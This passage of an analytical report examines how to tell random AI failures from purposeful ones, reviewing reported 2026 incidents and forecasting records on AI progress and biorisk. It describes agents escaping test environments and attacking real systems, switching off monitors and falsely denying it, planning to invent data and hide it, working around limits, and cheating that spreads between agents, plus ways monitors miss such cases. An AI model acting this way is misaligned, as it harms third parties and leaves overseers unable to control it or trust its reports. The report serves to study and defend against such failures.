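They also disagree about how much time there will be to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods tested on weak systems will have to work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages, when AI systems can resist control in some ways but can't take over. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. Shah and colleagues also rely on ability growing without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, although they think progress could become very fast in calendar time.

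If Barnett and colleagues are right, developers can correct many failures as they go, but only the ones somebody notices. Their evidence is that models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI patched the problems it saw. A fault that shows up only when nobody is checking would survive that process.

Worst-case thinking can also lead teams to spend time on remote dangers that they could have spent on likely ones. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a sceptic asks why security experts worry about exotic attacks when so many people choose "password" as their password. The expert answers that they have to guard against both. That may be true of a system whose failure would be catastrophic, but most teams can't fix everything.

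### Hazards or attackers

Safety engineers have a different objection, that threat modelling looks for threats to a system rather than harm the system could cause. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that safety work protects the surroundings from a system, while security work does the reverse. A method for finding out who could tamper with the pharmacy's agent isn't suited to measuring the harm the agent might do by itself.

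She recommends starting from hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm. One hazard at the pharmacy is that a patient receives the wrong dose. An analyst would then work back to every possible cause, such as a misreading by the agent, a tired pharmacist or a thief. Threat modelling is still part of this, because an attack is one way a hazard can arise.

Khlaaf also objects to treating "safe" as meaning "does what its makers intended". A self-driving car that is required to get into the right lane before a turn could do so by forcing other drivers to brake hard, so a separate safety rule has to limit how much it may disturb them. By the same reasoning, an agent that pursued exactly what the pharmacy wanted could still hurt people, a danger that the argument from search leaves out.

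She also doesn't think that AI systems fail the way disks wear out. Software fails systematically. A fault has a definite cause in the design and will recur until someone changes the design, so failure rates for hardware parts are little help. She would instead have developers describe the conditions in which a system is supposed to work and assess the hazards of each use separately. Car makers describe such conditions when they approve a self-driving car for motorways in clear weather but not for city streets. She concedes that nobody knows how to calculate the probability of many AI failures, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

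Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make almost the opposite complaint in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They think AI red teams, which test systems by playing the attacker, pay too little attention to real attackers. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on red teams in ordinary computer security. None of the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding system or breaking into its other software, and none of the computer-security papers reported attacking an AI component. They also cite critics who fault researchers for coaxing dangerous information out of a chatbot without checking whether a web search would have found it. Real attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it goes through the model. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to start with a particular attacker's goals, resources and habits, as other security teams do.

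The two complaints conflict less than they appear to, because Khlaaf mainly discusses harm that a system causes, while Sinha and colleagues mainly discuss people who attack or misuse it. They agree that much of what AI companies call red teaming is not red teaming. Khlaaf would call it stress testing, because the testers probe a model for harmful answers without checking whether the organisation could detect and stop an attack.

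Her objection depends on where an analyst draws the boundary of the system. If the agent is inside the boundary, an analyst looking for outside threats will overlook it. If the boundary is drawn around the pharmacy's records, the agent is outside, and the analyst can ask what it could read, change or delete, just as she would about an employee. Shah and colleagues do this when they treat a possibly misaligned AI as an "untrusted insider". Sinha and colleagues also note the parallel with insiders, but point out that security teams aren't used to software that is itself the adversary.

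The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked threat modelling of AI systems that attack the computers they run on as the field's fifth most cost-effective priority. Their ranking is an opinion about where to invest and doesn't show that the method works. The report also discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or monitoring.

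### When each method fits

None of these methods suits every AI system, and a single agent may need several. The table shows what must be true for each to be a good choice.

| Method | What would have to be true | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring failure rates | Failures don't depend on anyone's choices, and the tests resemble ordinary use | Disks wear out |
| Hazard analysis | The makers can describe the conditions of use, and the system doesn't look for ways round safeguards | The agent misreads 5.0 mg as 50 mg |
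| Threat modelling of people | Someone could gain by attacking the system or misusing it | A thief hides an instruction in a document |
| Treating the AI as an untrusted insider | A safeguard obstructs what the system pursues, and it can find another route | The agent records checks that nobody made |
| Designing so that nobody has to outwit it | The system could defeat any safeguard its makers devised | An agent far more capable than the staff |

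Staff can often change a safeguard and watch how the agent responds to find out whether they need to treat it as an insider. Suppose the agent falsely records 40 checks a week, and the pharmacy changes the software so that only a pharmacist's login can record one. If the false records stop and nothing replaces them, the agent had an ordinary fault, which the change fixed. But if the agent starts labelling new prescriptions as repeats, which don't need a check, its behaviour depends on the defence. Security methods then apply whether or not anyone thinks the agent intends harm.

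The test is less useful for an agent that can tell when staff are watching, because it might wait until they stop watching to mislabel an order. The pharmacy would then have to limit what the agent could do with a mislabelled order, or choose an agent that had no reason to mislabel one.

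## What AI incidents and tests show about random and purposeful failure

In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their agents did things nobody had asked for. We can ask the same question about these real systems that the pharmacy's staff asked about their agent: whether a failure is an ordinary fault or depends on what stands in the agent's way. Four signs help distinguish the two, and an agent trained only to get parcels out quickly could show all of them without any malice.

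| Sign | At the pharmacy | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure appears when something blocks the task | The agent records false checks only when the pharmacist is away | Software often breaks in unusual conditions |
| It continues after a refusal | The system rejects a false record, so the agent labels the order as a repeat | Some programs retry automatically |
| It changes when someone is watching | False records stop during audits | Staff may audit on quiet days |
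| It recurs in new settings | The pharmacy changes its software, and the agent finds a way past the new check | A bug recurs wherever the same code runs |

The last sign is weak on its own, but it is much stronger if the system does different things in different places and gets the same result each time. An ordinary bug usually does the same thing everywhere, with different results.

### Tasks the agents couldn't finish

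In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The test had 989 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved before the attack. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

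Some of that gap only reflects opportunity, since an agent stops working on a task once it has solved it. Discussing a task also isn't misbehaviour. But OpenAI called the unsolved tasks a "substantial contributor" to the misbehaviour, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had plenty of time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly gave a model an impossible task by accident. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's systems. Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models didn't try to cheat more often, which suggests that how developers train a model matters more than its ability.

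MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents told not to cheat sometimes do it anyway, even while referring to the instruction in their written reasoning.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published another set of cases in October. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of them as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, when a university's online analysis tool returned an error, one model exploited a flaw in the server to complete its calculations. Several other models got around a length limit Anthropic had put on some of their web tools.

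The same report describes what look like simple mistakes. One model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or because the model had accidentally closed it. Another had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted forms because it expected one more confirmation page. No restriction blocked either model, and submitting the forms didn't advance the task. A combined count of these cases and the university server case is of little use for understanding either kind of failure.

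### Monitors switched off

Two OpenAI cases from October are harder to classify. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), carrying ABC's account, says one agent suppressed alerts to OpenAI's security team during a repair job because it had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as covering the alerts. Another agent removed a monitor while making one program match another, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI says both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. It thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, though it has no "satisfying explanation".

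Neither monitor seems to have blocked the work, so we lack the clearest sign that the agents acted on purpose. A careless reading of the instructions would explain both removals. OpenAI could test this explanation by giving agents the same instructions for two sets of programs, one containing a monitor and the other containing a different part that the instructions could just as easily be read to exclude. Carelessness alone would explain agents removing 5 percent of each, but not 5 percent of the monitors and 1 percent of the other parts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI has seen several other agents launch software with monitoring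 turned off, which gives it more cases to examine.

AISI found that models often fail to acknowledge cheating when asked, and sometimes describe it as allowed. So the false denial, though it looks like a cover-up, may only show that the model is unreliable at reporting its past actions.

Better evidence of concealment comes from notes that agents write to themselves. An agent on a long job summarises its progress, then continues from the summary. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes summaries in which agents included instructions to hide mistakes. One agent had failed to find some historical data, and proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. It planned the concealment before anyone had questioned it, and the plan served the task. OpenAI's monitoring found this kind of behaviour in 2.15 percent of the summaries it checked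 while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent for a later model.

An unreleased OpenAI model inserted instructions unrelated to its work into 27 summaries, including one telling its successor to ignore the developer's messages. On the evidence so far, this looks more like a malfunction than the invented data does, even though it sounds more sinister. It was extremely rare, and OpenAI could see no obvious reward that would explain it.

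### Changing the evidence in front of a model

The most careful attempt to separate mistake from purpose concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercise instructions said the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup left them connected. In July, Anthropic concluded from the models' written reasoning that they had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated.

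If that was the whole explanation, correcting the belief should have stopped the attacks. In a September assessment, Anthropic re-ran three of the incidents from various points, and changed the evidence in front of some of the models:

- Claude Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, but its actions barely changed. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop.
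- Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised its target as a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.
- An unreleased research model had stopped during the original incident when it realised that the systems were real. In most of the re-runs it carried on, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

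A mistake about what it was permitted to do explains much of Opus 4.7's behavior. Mythos 5's actions hardly depended on its mistaken belief about reality, so that belief doesn't explain them. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and it found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight.

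Mythos 5's behaviour is hard to classify using Shah and colleagues' distinction between mistakes and knowing misbehaviour. The model repeatedly denied in its reasoning that the targets were real, but it behaved much as it would have if it had known they were. It is more useful for a defender to look at how the model responds to new evidence than to decide what it knew.

The incidents also show that an average can mislead. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs behind the first three incidents, or one run in 23,500. But when it built a simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The behaviour was rare in the transcripts mostly because models rarely faced that situation. The transcript and simulation rates aren't strictly comparable,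 since the transcripts cover several models and the newer models always said, correctly, that the environment was simulated before they did harm. Their 30 percent rate may therefore not carry over to real systems.

Purposeful failure of this sort can arise when training rewards success by any route, even if nobody teaches the model to be hostile. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 tasks that were vulnerable to reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had not behaved as badly before this training.

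### What a cheating rate predicts

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has launched a public tracker of how often AI models cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

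The rates are less informative about how a model fails. A model could score 4 percent by cheating in one run out of 25 in every scenario, or by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see the model cheat constantly. Fixed scenarios also can't include obstacles their designers didn't think of. Anthropic had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, which is roughly the situation Mythos 5 was in.

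Even low rates matter if agents often get the chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents meet such chances "many times a day in ordinary work". If an agent cheats 0.8 percent of the time, it has a 55 percent probability of cheating at least once in 100 independent chances. But the scenarios include chances to cheat by design, so estimating the number of incidents from this rate also requires knowing how common such chances are in practice.

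*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real programming sessions. It found severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success, each in about 2 percent of sessions. These per-session rates reflect the mix of easy and blocked tasks those programmers had, which could be quite different at another company.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports one study in which models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is for) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of the natural worry that models will behave better when tested. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test predicted the models' ranking better than it predicted how often each would misbehave.

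A change in behaviour when the model is watched is therefore the hardest sign to use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which is some evidence that an audience affects what it says. But a difference between tests and real use could come from what the model thinks the test measures. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* also reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

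### Cheating that spreads

The 55 percent figure assumed that each chance to cheat was independent of the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when agents see one another's work. The study ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and the design and predictions were recorded before each experiment began. Agents had to solve programming problems, but a faulty test rejected every correct program. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

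Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Other experiments kept the cheat the same and changed its label. In one, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of those cheats still cheated.

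The evidence is mixed on whether cheating carries over to new settings. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that hadn't seen one. But the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The habit seems to have stayed mostly within the conversation where it began.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Agents could see the code of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. That comparison isn't randomised, because after the first round, which agents had a cheating neighbour depended on how cheating had spread, so the experiments that changed only the label are better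 evidence of cause. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

The network results also come from a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems. In a separate comparison of models, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. So this kind of contagion doesn't affect all AI agents.

Still, this can seriously distort risk calculations. Suppose a company has two agents write the same program and trusts the result if they agree. If we take Vaid's 2 percent as the rate for an agent with no cheating neighbour, and neither agent sees the other's work, the chance that both cheat is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. If the second agent can read the first one's code and cheats 44 percent of the time after seeing a cheat, the chance is 0.02 × 0.44, or about one in 114. Using the first figure in the second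 case would be like multiplying the failure rates of safeguards that share a cause, except that here one failure helps to cause the next.

Cheating can spread among agents without any of them intending it. An agent that sees a cheat in the record may take it as permission, or may just reuse the code because it passes. When honest agents posted a warning in the team chat, cheating in the networks reached 12 percent after three rounds instead of 30 percent. In teams, the warning was much less effective once the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record.

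Agents can influence one another even when their developers think they are separate. Mediafax reports that OpenAI models in training left notes in an internal file store, and that agents in other runs read the notes and used them to improve their answers. OpenAI acknowledged that this could undermine the assumption that training and test examples are independent. If runs share notes this way, 1,000 of them give a tester less evidence than 1,000 separate trials would.

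A monitor can also fail in the same cases as the agent it watches. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor caught the other incidents it was tested on. But a low average miss rate is not very reassuring if the monitor misses the cases where the agent's justification is most convincing.

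### Malfunctions that look like plots, and patterns that look like glitches

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide while working through sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the police web page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A person who sent this tip would have been lying, but Anthropic's provisional view, according to Search Engine Journal, is that the model was making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

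That view is plausible. The model met no obstacle or refusal, and deceiving the police wouldn't have helped it with the exercise. People in Ames and Fiske's experiments overestimated damage they thought was deliberate. If people react to AI systems the same way, calling the tip a deception would make it seem more harmful than it was. The police had marked it as spam. They also complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which is fair whether or not the tip was a deception.

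Companies have also made the opposite error. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged training tasks that encouraged cheating, but Anthropic says human reviewers dismissed some flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A reviewer who sees one odd task at a time can nearly always find a harmless explanation for it, as Israeli officers did with each sign of Hamas's preparations.

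Considering incidents together makes both errors less likely. Suppose a fifth of an agent's tasks are blocked, as in the Hugging Face test. If its failures are random, a fifth of them should fall on blocked tasks. If they are attempts to get past obstacles, perhaps four-fifths should. A reviewer who starts out 10 percent sure that the failures are purposeful should be 31 percent sure after one failure on a blocked task, and 88 percent sure after three in a row on blocked tasks. The first failure doesn't prove purpose, but she would be wrong to dismiss the third as another glitch. Her calculation assumes that the three failures are independent and that nobody picked them out because they looked suspicious.

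### Incidents that companies don't publish

Published incidents don't meet the second of those conditions, because companies choose most of them and can choose only from what they have noticed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the posts for weeks. OpenAI then promised rules for reporting such behaviour. When it published its next six cases, it warned that they did not measure how often its models misbehave.

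The unpublished cases may be far more numerous. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), citing an Axios report, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not public. That number includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that the AI evaluation organisation METR compiled mainly from public reports, can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

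Published incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches harder will find more to disclose. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth break-in, and after finding it, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for others.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that since October, US officials have required AI companies to notify the parties affected by security incidents involving their models. The requirement should bring more break-ins and false tips to light. It may do little to reveal an agent that switches off its own company's monitor, since that affects nobody outside the company.

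## How forecasts of AI danger have compared with events

Even a complete list of past AI incidents couldn't show how dangerous next year's systems will be, so companies and governments also rely on forecasts. Some forecasts are about capability, such as when an AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Others are about harm, such as how likely someone is to cause an epidemic with AI's help. Researchers have begun to score the capability forecasts but have very few results for the harm forecasts, because the harms people fear most are rare or have never happened.

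### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts on those threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

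| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 percent. But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

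The participants also overestimated some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change was also hard for the Norwegian experts to beat on Ukraine.

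Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. According to Longterm Wiki, the median estimate was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The experts were less wrong about AI progress, which might be a reason to favor their estimate, but the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. The institute could have missed a link between judging AI progress well and judging AI risk well, because most of a person's score had nothing to do with AI.

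### Mathematics and epidemics

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, it asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave this a 60 percent chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

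By November 2026, at most about fourteen months after the forecast, AI had begun to solve Millennium Prize Problems, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. As a yes-or-no forecast, 60 percent earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the timing was much more surprising. An expert who spread her 60 percent evenly over the forecast period would have given about a 5 percent chance to a solution that soon, and less if she expected AI to keep improving.

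Forecasts of harm are harder to check. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

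Nobody can score either number until the end of 2028, and the result will be almost no evidence of which was better. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7 percent if the risk is 0.3 percent, and 98.5 percent if it is 1.5 percent. Even ten years without one would only slightly favour the lower figure.

The ability that a conditional forecast depends on is easier to observe. When researchers set out to measure how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory, leading models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks, including ones that tested troubleshooting.

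### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

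Five people succeeded without AI and four succeeded with it. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what almost everyone had expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected forecasts from 77 people who did not yet know the results. The table compares the median forecasts with the results and with the success rates Hong and colleagues had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

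| Source | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8 percent | 40.4 percent |
| 17 virologists | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| 30 superforecasters | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| All 77 forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although the groups are small and the differences between them may be partly luck. Their main error was to greatly overestimate how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double.

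In this case forecasters expected too much of AI, after expecting too little of it in 2022. Both errors are possible because a benchmark measures whether a model can answer a well-posed question, while a novice has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

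AI helped novices much more on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

The laboratory trial is weak evidence that AI was no help. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Some results suggested a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they chose that analysis after seeing how few people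 had finished.

The trial also does not show the limit of what later models could do. It tested models from mid-2025, and their mistakes with DNA sequences were one thing that held participants back. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make far fewer such mistakes and that novices will probably get better at using AI. They warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which someone trying to make a weapon would have to obtain.

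After learning the results, forecasters predicted that 7 percent of people with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. Half of the answers fell between 6 and 7.5 percent. The forecasters had all just seen the same result and one another's forecasts, so their close agreement doesn't show that the forecast is accurate. In a group of 77, chance alone could easily move the success rate by three percentage points.

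The forecasters' estimates of harm changed less. Before the results, the median forecaster estimated a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards, the median estimate was 0.2 percent. Forecasters put the chance at 0.7 percent when asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of the others. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was only part of what an attacker would need to cause an epidemic.

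### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Unlike outside forecasters, an AI company has a stake in its forecasts of AI danger, because it has to judge dangers that it is helping to create. There is also some evidence that only its staff can see. One of these dangers is that AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI, leaving less time to check that each new model is safe.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years' progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. In August 2026 the company reported that progress had sped up, but "by less than a factor of 2". It also invited the evaluation organisation METR to examine its internal data.

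After eleven weeks of work, METR concluded in November that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speedup came from using AI in the research.

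Anthropic's statement of "less than a factor of 2" may have been literally true. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it worked through the company's private figures. But the phrase also covers 1.1, and a reader planning precautions would treat 1.1 very differently from 1.97. The data were also too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate from test scores was 1.9, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8.

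If crossing a threshold would require a company to take expensive precautions, the company has a reason to conclude that it is still just below it. That doesn't prove the incentive caused the understatement. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access, and people with no such incentive also guessed too low. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong.

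METR could be wrong too. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one model in the data, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. METR relied more on other evidence, but Anthropic removed most of it from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make the work harder to check, but says that publishing the details could show rivals how to speed up.

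Days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Acting on a forecast makes sense when precautions take time to build, because a company that waited for proof that its research had doubled in speed would still be improving its security while the faster research produced new models. METR could later check Anthropic's forecast if the company gives it access again, but the forecast concerns the speed of research and doesn't give a probability that anyone will come to harm.

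### Estimates that nobody can score yet

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10 percent. He judges current models to be low-risk, but his estimate covers systems that developers haven't built yet. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over a decade would be about 1 percent a year.

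Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, puts the chance that companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and thinks AI systems would then probably take over. It should be possible to score the first forecast by late 2027, given an agreed definition of superintelligence, but the second can be tested only if superintelligence is built by then.

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody would be left to score them. If humanity survives the decade, someone who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction gets a Brier score of 0.01, and someone who gave 0.1 percent gets 0.000001. Lower Brier scores are better, so the lower estimate will always score better, regardless of which was better supported.

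Public opinion is even further from a testable forecast. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone can be very concerned about a 1 percent chance of extinction, so the poll shows how many people are worried but doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score.

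### From capability to catastrophe

A forecaster who correctly predicted AI's progress in mathematics has shown some understanding of how AI improves, but not that she can judge the other things a catastrophe depends on. For an AI-assisted epidemic to happen, someone has to want to cause it, obtain the materials and avoid detection, and the disease has to spread faster than health authorities can contain it.

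Suppose two forecasters each give a 90 percent chance that AI will soon be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. One puts the chance that this ability would lead to a disaster at 5 percent, and the other puts it at 0.05 percent. If the ability arrives, both get an excellent score of 0.01, although their estimates of disaster differ by a factor of 100.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, has the speed of AI research doubling in early 2027. If METR is right, the doubling came a few months earlier than that. In the scenario's darker ending, AI has killed almost everyone by 2030. An early doubling would make the scenario's timetable more credible, but it would be hardly any evidence about whether people would lose control of the resulting systems.

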